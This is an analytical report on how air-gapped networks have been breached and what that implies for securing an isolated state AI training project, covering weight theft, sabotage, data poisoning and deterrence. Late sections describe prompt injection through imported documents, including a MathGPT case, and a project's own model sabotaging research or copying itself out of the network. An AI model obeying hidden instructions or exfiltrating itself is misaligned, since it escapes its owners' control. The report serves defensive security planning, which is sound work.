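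The cases differ most in how much data the attackers got out. The only large theft with a published figure is South Korea's, at 235 gigabytes, and the attackers there had a live connection. Live control probably explains the difference, since a USB drive can hold that much data too.

No public evidence shows that security software on an isolated network raised the first alarm in any of the seven cases. Where it is known how an intrusion was discovered, the discovery began with a slow computer, a worm that had spread too far, or a security company's own research.

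### ESET's survey of 17 toolkits

Seven cases are too few to show much about attackers' methods. The widest comparison is ESET's (2021) survey of every toolkit then known to target air-gapped networks. Its researchers used material published by more than ten organisations and did some analysis of their own to settle technical details. Seventeen toolkits, including Agent.btz and Stuxnet, had the hidden offline channel that the survey required. Four of them had come to light in the first half of 2020.

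The main findings were:

- All 17 used USB drives to carry data across the gap.
- All 17 attacked Windows, and ESET found no sign of parts built for other operating systems.
- All 17 were designed for some form of espionage.
- More than 75% used malicious shortcut or autorun files on USB drives, either to infect the first isolated machine or to spread from there.
- About half could only send data out.

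Even the toolkits that could receive commands mostly supported only a few, such as stealing files that matched a pattern or running a program already on the drive. Some were built to copy certain files in a single visit, without trying to stay on the machine.

Stuxnet counts as espionage in the list because it also collected information about Siemens projects on infected computers, according to SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage*. ESET's third finding therefore doesn't mean that attackers cross air gaps only to spy.

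All 17 toolkits used USB drives, but other toolkits may not. If 16% of all such toolkits used something else, a random sample of 17 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none of them. The toolkits' focus on Windows probably reflects what the victims were using, and it is not proof that other systems are safe.

Toolkits made public later fit most of this pattern. Those used by GoldenJackal, TetrisPhantom and Ruby Jumper all relied on USB drives, attacked Windows and collected information. They fit the fourth finding less well, because only Ruby Jumper used shortcut files. GoldenJackal probably disguised a program as a folder, and TetrisPhantom hid its code in the program that unlocks a secure drive. GoldenJackal's embassy toolkit and Ruby Jumper could also carry instructions into the isolated network, which about half of the older toolkits could not. Three examples are too few to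 establish that these differences are a trend.

South Korea's breach falls outside ESET's survey because the attackers used a network connection and didn't need an offline channel. The infection in Japan would fall outside it too if the army is right that the malware only copied itself. ESET's finding about USB drives therefore describes toolkits, and an owner who took drives to be the only danger would overlook network connections, the route used in the largest reported theft.

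### Late discovery and a skewed sample

ESET could only survey what somebody had already found. Because isolated machines send no telemetry, the survey probably over-represents toolkits with a connected half.

The same lack of visibility delays discovery. One sample of USBStealer, a toolkit used by the espionage group Sednit, dates from 2005, but nobody described the toolkit publicly until 2014. USBferry was active from 2014 and became public in 2020. These gaps of nine and six years tend to understate the typical delay, because they exclude toolkits that researchers have not yet found.

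Researchers also have trouble telling when a toolkit is no longer in use. Most of the 17 seemed to fall out of use soon after someone exposed them. SecurityWeek gives two possible explanations: the operators may have abandoned them, or the security software on isolated machines may not have been updated to recognise them. Outside observers cannot tell which is true, and the second would be much worse for the networks' owners because the toolkits could still be running undetected.

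The three toolkits known only from leaks offer a rough check on how many toolkits security companies miss. They appear in Vault 7, the CIA documents that WikiLeaks began publishing in 2017, and the documents describe them as in operation at times between 2013 and 2016. If security companies normally found half of all such toolkits, the chance of missing all three would be one in eight. This is weak evidence that they find fewer than half, and weaker still if the CIA hides its tools better than most, as it may well do.

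### SolarWinds and the connected networks

Breaches of connected government networks suggest what isolation might be preventing. The best-known is the SolarWinds operation, which came to light in December 2020. According to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software many agencies used to monitor their networks. The attackers hid a backdoor in an Orion update. Russia denied involvement.

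Roughly 18,000 organisations downloaded the update. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021) that by February 2021 investigators had found that the attackers went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. She added that any files or emails on a compromised network had probably been exposed.

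A single operation therefore reached about as many government bodies as all the cases in the table, which cover eighteen years. Nobody can calculate a rate from that comparison without knowing how many isolated networks exist. It is more useful to compare what happened to different networks that installed the same update.

CISA (2021) agreed in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from the Orion servers would have neutralised the malware. It had seen networks where a firewall blocked the malware's attempts to connect and no further intrusion followed. An air gap also cuts off malware that needs instructions from outside, so this is some of the best public evidence that isolation works.

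The attackers followed up on fewer than one in a hundred of the organisations that downloaded the update, so most networks without a firewall that blocked the connections also escaped further intrusion. The blocked connections are therefore better evidence that the firewall helped than the lack of a later intrusion. CISA cautioned that this measure would not stop every kind of intrusion and might be impractical for some agencies.

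Officials consistently said that they had found no sign of the attackers in classified systems. The Department of Justice said that the attackers might have read around 3% of the mailboxes in its Microsoft email system, and that it had no indication that classified systems were affected. The Pentagon had 1,500 copies of Orion, 560 of them with the backdoor, but its sensors and search teams found no compromise, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Not Compromised by SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange Hacks, Official Says* (2021). *DoD Looks Into Networks for Signs of Breach Amid SolarWinds Orion Compromise* (Edwards, 2020) had already relayed a report in December 2020 of no breach in the Pentagon's classified or unclassified networks.

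The Pentagon's unclassified networks escaped too, so isolation may not be what protected the isolated ones. Rob Joyce, then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, credited central control, which let commanders order fixes across the whole military and get reports back, according to Federal News Network. An official at US Cyber Command said at an event covered by The Record that layers of defence had kept the attackers from advancing beyond a "toehold".

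The attackers may not have tried to reach classified systems. CISA thought they mainly wanted sensitive but unclassified communications and new openings for supply-chain attacks. Isolation could be part of the reason, since spies who expect that malware on a classified network couldn't send data out might well settle for unclassified email.

Outsiders can check little of this. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Department of Defense Components' Response to the SolarWinds Orion Compromise* (2022) is classified, though a redacted copy exists. In *Future Cybersecurity Architectures*, McKeown, Joyce and Chase (2021) told senators that the attackers had not compromised the military's network, but that the department must assume somebody had. They meant this assumption as a principle for designing defences, and it is a sensible one.

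The US courts responded to SolarWinds by isolating some of their files. Under new rules described in U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Addresses Cybersecurity Breach* (2021), lawyers had to submit highly sensitive documents on paper or on a secure device such as a thumb drive, and courts stored them on a stand-alone computer. Attackers later reportedly breached the courts' connected systems again. By then, courts had adopted different definitions of which documents needed this protection, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Courts Said to Suffer Hack Similar to Earlier Breach*. An isolated computer can protect only the files that people put on it, and these files could arrive by thumb drive, the most common way for malware to reach an isolated computer.

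### High costs or hidden breaches

The other main evidence that isolation works is the kind of attacker who gets past it. All 17 toolkits came from advanced persistent threat groups, which, as ESET notes, typically work for states. Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems* links toolkits to groups from China and South Korea and to one with probable ties to the NSA. If only states have the resources to cross an air gap, isolation keeps out nearly all other attackers.

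SecurityWeek lists seven toolkits that are confidently attributed to a known group and seven that are not, in addition to the three from the CIA leak. The belief that states were involved in the second seven presumably rests partly on the malware's sophistication. If so, using those toolkits as evidence that only states can cross air gaps is partly circular.

Criminals might also have stayed away from isolated networks for lack of interest, since they have plenty of connected victims. Whatever the reason, they do seem to have stayed away, because a gang that encrypted the files on an isolated network would have to tell the owner to collect a ransom, and some of those owners would probably have gone public. Spies don't have to tell their victims, so the small number of known espionage cases is much weaker evidence that such intrusions are rare.

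The CIA's experience suggests that breaches of isolated networks could be common and go unnoticed. After WikiLeaks published the agency's hacking tools, an internal task force examined how it had lost them. According to TechTarget, the tools came from a system where the agency did not monitor users' activity, and it learned of the theft a year later from WikiLeaks' announcement. *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, quotes the task force's admission that if a hostile state had taken the tools and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss". The task force thought the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems.

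Governments also keep quiet about breaches they do find. In the American, South Korean and Japanese cases, unnamed officials, an opposition lawmaker and a newspaper with leaked documents revealed that malware had reached closed military networks before the military did. All three countries have a free press and an elected legislature. Where governments face less scrutiny, similar breaches have probably stayed secret, so the public record likely omits some countries entirely.

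Breaches of connected networks can also go undetected for months. The SolarWinds campaign probably began by February 2020 and possibly in October 2019, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021) reports that it went on for at least ten months before the security company FireEye found it. Japan's army took about as long to find the malware on its drives. GAO found that agencies differed in how well they had preserved their data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. SC Media reports that only nine agencies could say with confidence whether such activity had taken place on their networks. Any comparison of isolated and connected networks should therefore allow for undetected breaches in both.

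The public record can't show that breaches of isolated networks are rare, but it gives better evidence that isolation makes them harder, because that evidence doesn't depend on counting breaches. Intelligence services have built toolkits that need four trips by USB drive to steal one file, have hidden radios inside computer parts, and reportedly recruited an engineer to get into Natanz. They would hardly have gone to such trouble if there had been an easy way in. Many of these attacks may still succeed, and a determined state can clearly manage the effort.

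### Insiders who carry the files out

An insider avoids nearly all of that effort. Around the start of 2010, Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of reports from classified networks onto a disc and later gave them to WikiLeaks. The US military had banned thumb drives after Agent.btz but still used discs, which are just as easy to take home.

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, reportedly did much the same in 2013. An insider also took the CIA's hacking tools, a theft that the Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Shulte Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison* describes as the largest data breach in the agency's history. All three insiders already had access to classified systems and could choose what to take, so they didn't have to get malware across a gap or wait for somebody else to carry a drive.

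Isolation puts some obstacles in the way of an insider, who cannot upload files from a desk and has to carry something out of the building or photograph the screen. But this helps only if somebody is checking. The CIA task force found that users shared administrators' passwords, that old data stayed available to them indefinitely and that the agency had no effective controls on removable media. According to SecurityWeek, the task force also admitted that the CIA had been too slow to add safeguards it knew were necessary after breaches at other agencies.

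On 16 November 2026 the head of the Indian Air Force, Air Chief Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, told a security conference, "Our networks are air-gapped, so people cannot do cyber attack on that", and said this was producing an insider threat, according to Free Press Journal's *‘Espionage, Not Honey Trap’*. He was speaking during the trial of an Indian wing commander accused of giving classified information to a suspected Pakistani intelligence operative. Besides honey traps, Dixit mentioned loan sharks and multi-level marketing schemes, which presumably give a foreign service a hold over people who owe money.

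His first claim is too strong, since attackers have got malware into several networks whose owners believed the same thing. His second is convincing, because an intelligence service that can't attack an isolated network remotely has more reason to recruit someone who already works there. Good isolation could therefore increase attempts to recruit insiders, even while it reduces the total risk.

### Broken rules and a flawed idea

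Some of these breaches happened because people did not keep the network isolated, and others happened even though they did. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the attack would have worked if everyone had followed the rules.

In Japan, following the rules would probably have prevented the infection. According to the army, a soldier brought in an unauthorised drive, and staff skipped a scan that should have caught an old type of malware. South Korea's military had also broken its own regulations by connecting its intranet to the internet.

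GoldenJackal and TetrisPhantom designed their attacks to work on people who followed the rules. Their victims only had to move files between computers, as their jobs required, and TetrisPhantom's victims used the approved encrypted drive. These attacks exploit a weakness in isolation itself, which relies on people to carry data across the gap even though they can't see what else is on the drive. Insiders exploit a related weakness, since isolation also depends on the loyalty of the people with access.

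Agent.btz falls somewhere in between. Carrying drives between networks seems to have been normal practice at the time, but an up-to-date scanner might have detected the worm because it belonged to a familiar family.

The remedies differ too. An owner can reduce rule-breaking by automating scans, disabling spare USB ports and regularly searching for forgotten connections. Stricter discipline does little against an attack that uses the permitted route, so the owner has to move less data across the gap or inspect it more thoroughly on the way.

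Any estimate of how well isolation protects a network should include the chance that somebody breaks the rules, because in a large organisation somebody eventually will. For example, if each computer on a network of 20,000 has a one in 100,000 chance per year of being wrongly connected to the internet, the chance of at least one such connection is about 18% in a year and 63% over five years.

South Korea's breach involved both kinds of failure. The attackers had reportedly hidden malware in the security company's software, so an administrator might well have carried that software across by hand even if the military had kept its two networks apart. But without the forbidden connection, the attackers would have had no quick way to get 235 gigabytes out.

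## What the record implies for an isolated state AI project

The victims so far were mostly networks of Windows computers used for office work or engineering. At a large AI training site, thousands of servers instead work on one calculation for weeks or months and produce model weights that would fit on a few hard drives. There is no well-documented public case of an attack on an isolated site of this kind, so the risks have to be judged by analogy with older cases.

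### How a training site differs from past victims

Training clusters normally run Linux, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST. All 17 toolkits in ESET's survey attacked Windows, so none would run on such a cluster without changes. This protects a site from old malware but probably not from a state, which can pay for new malware. The staff are also likely to have ordinary laptops, and an engineer's laptop was one of the likely ways into Natanz.

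AI software for Linux has weaknesses of its own. The American research organisation RAND warned in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that common tools such as PyTorch and CUDA depend on too much other software to be reliably secure. Attackers once got a malicious package into a test version of PyTorch for Linux, and it took sensitive data from the computers that installed it. An air gap would have stopped the package from sending that data over the internet, but not from running.

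A training site also holds more value in one place than a typical office network. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes an unprecedented concentration of value in the equipment, weights, algorithms and training data. A thief would know which files to look for.

The biggest difference between an AI project and earlier isolated networks is how much has to come in. An embassy can run an isolated computer on a few files a week, but a training project needs terabytes of text, images and code, as well as software updates, new firmware (the software built into hardware), new processors and spare parts. It also needs outside firms to install and repair the servers, power supply and cooling. RAND extends supply-chain checks even to the air conditioners. A shortage of AI chips makes this harder, because operators of new data centres often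 settle for less suitable processors with weaker isolation, according to a Lava Labs analysis reported by SecurityWeek.

An isolated state AI project could also span several sites. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with security staff from leading AI companies, proposes an air-gapped network that may join several data centres and remote offices through encrypted links. Such a network would resemble a closed military network more than an unplugged machine. The draft requires at least two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link, but lists as an open question whether that would keep out a hostile state.

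### Which past ways in still work

The table gives a judgement on each route from the earlier cases.

| Way in | Past example | At a training site |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut or autorun file on a USB drive | Agent.btz, Ruby Jumper | Weak against Linux servers, still useful against staff laptops running Windows |
| Tampered program on an approved drive | TetrisPhantom | Works if attackers write a Linux version and staff use such drives |
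| Contractor's laptop or drive | Stuxnet | Works well, since outside firms must maintain the equipment |
| Security product or update | South Korea's military | Works well, since there is more software and firmware to update |
| Accidental connection | South Korea's military | Works, and a large site has more equipment to connect wrongly |
| Disloyal insider | The CIA leak | Works for ideas and passwords, harder for complete weights |

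Owners can do more about USB drives than about other routes of attack. RAND recommends removing the USB ports, or filling them with epoxy, on machines that hold model weights. That would defeat nearly every toolkit described so far, at least on those machines.

Accidental connections are harder to deal with. Many classified US networks continually test their isolation with software that tries to reach the internet from inside. One expert told RAND that such networks communicated unintentionally with the outside about 300 times a year. This is one person's figure, and RAND does not say whether it covers one network or many, or how long the connections lasted. Most may have been too brief for anyone to use. Still, the figure suggests that South Korea's forgotten link was an extreme example of a common mistake.

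Attackers might also cause such a connection on purpose. RAND describes how they could disrupt an important service so that engineers rushing to fix it plug an outside device into the isolated network. Engineers on a training project would be under strong pressure to do this, because each day of downtime leaves a very expensive cluster idle. RAND recommends keeping the ban on outside devices even during outages, but managers would find that rule hard to follow in a race with a rival state.

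Attackers could also get in through the hardware, a route about which the older cases offer little evidence. Thiergart and colleagues warn that anyone who can alter a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. They want owners to test a sample of AI processors before accepting a delivery. Suppose, for illustration, that ten processors in a delivery of 100,000 had a backdoor. If the owner thoroughly tested 1,000 processors from the delivery, the chance of testing even one of the ten would be about 10%. Their draft also requires processors to accept only firmware with the manufacturer's digital signature. This stops outsiders from altering the firmware, but not attackers who have got inside the manufacturer, as attackers reportedly did at the South Korean security company.

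### Theft of the weights

Model weights are worth stealing because the thief gets a trained model without paying for the training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a theft could erase years of a country's technological lead and that the thief could remove the model's safeguards.

RAND's study drew on interviews with 32 experts and sets out five security levels, each including all the measures of the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 cover amateurs and ordinary professional attackers. A system at SL3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. SL4 is for the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, and SL5 is for most of the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority. Thiergart and colleagues picture one of these top-priority operations as involving about 1,000 people over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

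Higher security levels rely more on isolation. At SL3, an isolated network is one of several acceptable ways for researchers to work with the weights. At SL4, the weights must be on physically separate equipment with a few controlled connections, and hardware limits how much data can leave. At SL5, the main option is a network with no outside connection, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave it each month by any means.

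RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. So it treats isolation as close to essential against the strongest attackers, but far from enough. SL5 requires eight independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail, and an air gap is only one of them. The experts disagreed most about these upper levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

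The output limit protects weights better than most secrets because a frontier model takes up terabytes, while a battle plan is a small file that can leave in a moment. RAND warns against relying too much on that size, because a thief could store each weight in only four bits, and even a quarter of some models might be useful. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. A four-bit copy would take up 500 gigabytes and need ten months to leave at 50 gigabytes a month. A quarter of that copy would need two and a half months. Both figures assume that the thief could use the whole allowance without being caught by the people who review each transfer.

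*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) finds that compression makes stealing model weights more practical, but still lists strict upload limits among the simplest and most effective defences. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they would prevent theft with little disruption to legitimate users, while others thought they would fail to prevent it and badly disrupt those users' work.

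Thiergart and colleagues center their draft on "weight enclaves", small isolated networks that hold the weights inside the larger air-gapped one, with hardware that caps outgoing data. They have not yet settled on a number for the cap. To move the weights to another enclave, someone has to carry them on an encrypted drive. This brings back removable media, now holding the project's most valuable files. The encryption should protect the files if somebody steals the drive, unless the thief can also get the key, which is short enough to leak in seconds or minutes through one of the covert channels demonstrated in the laboratory.

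A more ambitious idea is a sealed device that can run and adjust a model but has no way to output the model's weights. RAND recommends developing one for SL5, but knew of no working example in 2024.

It's hard to say how likely theft is in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed public case of model weights being stolen as of December 2025. RAND does count one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked and could not be recalled, citing reports about Meta and Mistral. This public record is weak evidence about a secret state project, whose owner would have good reason to hide a theft.

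Isolation protects ideas much less well than it protects weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of the methods behind a model, and it lists 44 ways of stealing such knowledge. A rival with enough computing power might prefer to learn the methods by recruiting or questioning staff and then train its own model, without ever needing to touch the isolated network.

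Official standards for such sites are still being written. A July 2026 NIST workshop included sessions on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). NIST's own draft analysis offers only basic recommendations so far. NIST drafted it in response to the Trump administration's call for new standards for high-security AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

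### Sabotage of the training

RAND's 2024 study covered only theft, not attacks such as poisoned training data. A site that met SL5 would therefore not necessarily be safe from sabotage, although many of the same measures would help.

Limiting outgoing data may be the best protection against theft, but it does not prevent sabotage. Malware on a training cluster could damage equipment, as Stuxnet did, or, like fast16, quietly introduce errors into calculations.

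An attacker could also reach an isolated AI project through poisoned training data, a route that none of the earlier cases used. The attacker writes text, images or code designed to give a model a hidden fault, then puts it where the project is likely to collect it. Developers often gather training data from public websites, so the attacker may never have to approach the isolated network, because the owner unknowingly brings the poisoned material in with the rest of the data.

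Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area until software has screened it and people have reviewed anything suspicious. They admit that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and that this remains an open research problem. People can review only a tiny part of a training set measured in terabytes. The air gap gives no protection against poisoned data that passes the screening.

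If malware crashes a training run, the staff can usually restart it from a saved copy and lose days or weeks. Silent errors like those from fast16 are harder to deal with. Repeating part of the calculation on separate equipment could expose tampering with the hardware or software, but not poisoned data, because both runs would use the same data.

An AI training project may be a harder target than Natanz in one respect. Stuxnet's makers could study a plant whose layout stayed the same for years. AI researchers change their code constantly, so sabotage tailored to that code could stop working within weeks. Attackers would probably aim at parts that change slowly, such as processor firmware or widely used software libraries. This is an inference, since nobody has published a case of sabotage on an isolated training cluster.

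### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists would like AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) summarises the idea as rivals sabotaging any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI alone. Because states would expect this, none would make such a bid.

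*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks of increasing severity, from hacking and poisoned models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. It argues that deterrence through such attacks is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. An air gap makes both the monitoring and the sabotage more difficult.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that states would find it harder to follow each other's AI progress than the proposal's supporters admit. AI has no international inspectors like those who reported on Natanz, and isolating a project would also cut off much of what a rival might learn by hacking.

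*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. On this view, a government that isolated its project well might reduce the risk of theft but increase the risk of an air strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue in reply to critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If they are right, threats of sabotage will come whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and it is better to make them predictable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, answer that AI differs too much from nuclear weapons, partly because the rules of engagement are far less clear. MIRI, a research institute that favours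 halting the development of smarter-than-human AI, adds in *Refining MAIM* that MAIM also requires some stage of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time.

The history of air-gap attacks partly supports the critics on timing. At least two years passed between the first known version of Stuxnet and the breakages at Natanz, and toolkits that rely on USB drives are also slow. A state that had to stop a rival within a few months could not count on such methods. Still, several air gaps have failed, so the rival could not assume that its own would hold. Isolation would probably leave covert sabotage possible but too unreliable to deter anyone.

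### What a site loses without cloud-connected defences

When the vendor of a cloud-connected defence detects an attack on one customer, it can within hours or even minutes send the others a way of detecting it. An isolated site gets the same information only when somebody carries it in. The vendor also can't see what is happening at the site, and this lack of visibility let some toolkits run at such sites for years.

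Patches arrive late for the same reason. RAND's SL3 requires staff to install critical security updates within two days on their own devices and within seven on production systems. The levels are cumulative, so an isolated SL5 site has to meet the same deadlines while carrying every update across by hand. Each update is also a possible way in for attackers, as South Korea's military found with its antivirus server. Staff should therefore inspect and test each update before installing it, but they may not be able to do this carefully and still meet the deadlines.

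The site also loses the help of outside analysts, who have seen many more attacks than any one organisation. At SL4, RAND wants continuous checks for intruders on every device with access. It suggests that security companies such as CrowdStrike or Mandiant could do them, but it also forbids third parties any access to the weights or the protected equipment. A project could have outsiders check the less sensitive machines and employ its own experts for the rest. RAND suggests a security team of about 100 people, including at least ten who have dealt with capable state hackers. A government could afford this more easily than most companies, though such people are scarce.

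It is unclear how much difference all this would make. Connected defences also miss intrusions, as the SolarWinds operation showed. But that operation came before the current generation of AI tools, so it provides little evidence of how well a connected site could defend itself in 2026.

An isolated site can recover part of the loss, for example by bringing in new detection rules every day on a disc or through an inward data diode. Thiergart and colleagues expect owners to collect signs of known attacks from outside sources and to rescan old data whenever their detection tools improve. Neither practice requires data to leave the site.

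The owner can also keep cloud-connected defences everywhere outside the air gap. Staff need offices with email and internet access, and suppliers have their own networks. Attackers have tended to start in such places, and catching them there may matter more than anything the owner installs inside the gap.

### Which AI defences can run inside

Powerful AI models can run outside the public cloud. US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through a military system made by Palantir, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by September 2026 the Pentagon had enough AI work on classified systems that its planned move away from Anthropic's models would be a substantial migration. Officials were also deploying frontier models tuned for military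 use.

These examples show that a model can do useful work on a classified network, but such a network may have guarded gateways, in which case it is not air-gapped. And Central Command was using Claude in a military campaign, not to look for intruders.

The Pentagon's migration shows that a project relying on one company's model to defend its network might also have to replace that model at short notice. Behind an air gap, this would mean importing and checking a large set of weights and new software.

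Security companies have begun to sell AI tools for isolated sites. SentinelOne, which analysed fast16, is extending its products to air-gapped sites and promising AI protection there, according to DataCenterNews' *AI Data stories*. The vendor's promise doesn't show how well the tools perform without a connection.

An AI project is unusually well placed to run its own defences because it has the processors, the models and people who understand both. A model inside the network could read activity logs around the clock, review new code and test updates before anyone installs them. It would have less information about recent attacks than a connected service, but it could be trained to recognise normal activity on that network. This work would take some computing power away from training.

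Such a model would also become a target. Thiergart and colleagues warn about data designed to deceive AI systems that review code. If the same hostile data reached the model in training and the model guarding it, both might fail together. A guard model from a separate source, trained on different data, would reduce that risk.

### Malware that makes its own decisions

Some of the older toolkits used a command channel because their makers could not predict everything the malware would find. Malware carrying an AI model might examine an isolated computer on its own, work out which files mattered and change its methods when something failed. This is speculation, since none of the published analyses of the earlier cases describes such malware.

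Malware that made its own decisions would probably help saboteurs more than thieves. Stuxnet's pressure attack could not have adapted to changes at Natanz, but such malware might have. A thief would still need a way to get the data out. The malware's makers would be unable to call it off if they changed their minds, which might worry a government that wanted to avoid escalation.

A capable AI model takes up gigabytes and needs a powerful processor, so malware that carried one would be conspicuous on most isolated networks, such as an embassy's desktop computers. But large files and busy processors are normal on a training cluster. The malware also might not have to bring a model, because it could try to use one already there.

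People have long been able to turn an AI system against its owner through the text it reads. RAND describes a case in which someone gave MathGPT, an application that used AI to turn questions into program code, an input that made it write harmful code and exposed private settings. An AI agent on an isolated network might similarly follow hostile instructions hidden in imported documents, which would then act as a slow, one-way command channel. These documents would be difficult to screen for the same reason that training data is.

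The project's own model could also be the intruder. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the network as a kind of insider threat, though their first draft has no measures specifically against it. An air gap can't keep out a model that staff created inside it, but the limit on outgoing data and rules about which code may run near the weights would still apply.

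### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation can show how isolation and weaker defences might balance out. Suppose a theft has three steps. The attacker has to get in, spread to the computers that matter and return the data. Sabotage needs only the first two. The chance of success is then:

- Theft = entry × spread × return
- Sabotage = entry × spread

Each figure in the table is the chance that a step succeeds if all the steps before it have succeeded. The figures are invented because the public record contains no real ones.

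| Site | Entry | Spread | Return | Theft | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Isolated, equally good defence inside | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.05 |
| Isolated, weaker defence inside | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.09 |
| Connected, much better AI defence | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

With equally good defences, isolation makes theft about 13 times less likely and sabotage five times less likely. If losing the cloud-connected defence raises the chance of spreading from 0.5 to 0.9, isolation makes theft only about seven times less likely and sabotage three times less likely. Isolation does more against theft because it lowers the chance of two of the three steps, entry and return.

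Weaker defence inside the isolated site cannot reverse this result by itself. Even if every intruder who got in managed to spread, the chance of sabotage there would be 0.10, well below 0.25. If the chance of spreading is 0.9, the isolated site becomes the worse choice against sabotage once the chance of entry passes about 0.28, and against theft once it passes about 0.74. Careless contractors or a forgotten connection could raise the chance of entry that far, and a forgotten connection would also make it easier to get data out.

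The result could also change if connected defences became much better. In the table's last row, an excellent AI defence cuts the chance of spreading at the connected site to 0.1. That site is then safer from sabotage than the isolated site with weaker defences, but more exposed to theft. The same is true whenever that chance is between about 0.07 and 0.18, so the right choice in this range depends on whether the government is more worried about theft or sabotage of its model. Below about 0.07, the connected site is safer from both.

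Treating the steps separately can hide important links between them. An insider who lets malware in can probably also carry data out. Suppose half the successful entries at the isolated site involved such a person, who had a 0.9 chance of getting the data out, while the chance for the other half remained 0.3. The average would rise to 0.6, which would double the chance of theft in the case with weaker defences from 0.027 to 0.054.

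The table also covers only one attempt, but a state can try again. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one successful sabotage would be 94% at the ordinary connected site and 61% at the isolated site with weaker defences. For theft, the figures would be 89% and 24%. Isolation still helps, but much less than one would expect from the figures for a single attempt.

Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and defenders who notice an attempt may close the route it used. Attempts against an isolated site are also slower and more expensive, so there may be fewer of them. If the attacker could make only two attempts in the time it would take to make ten against a connected site, the chance of sabotage at the isolated site would be about 17%.
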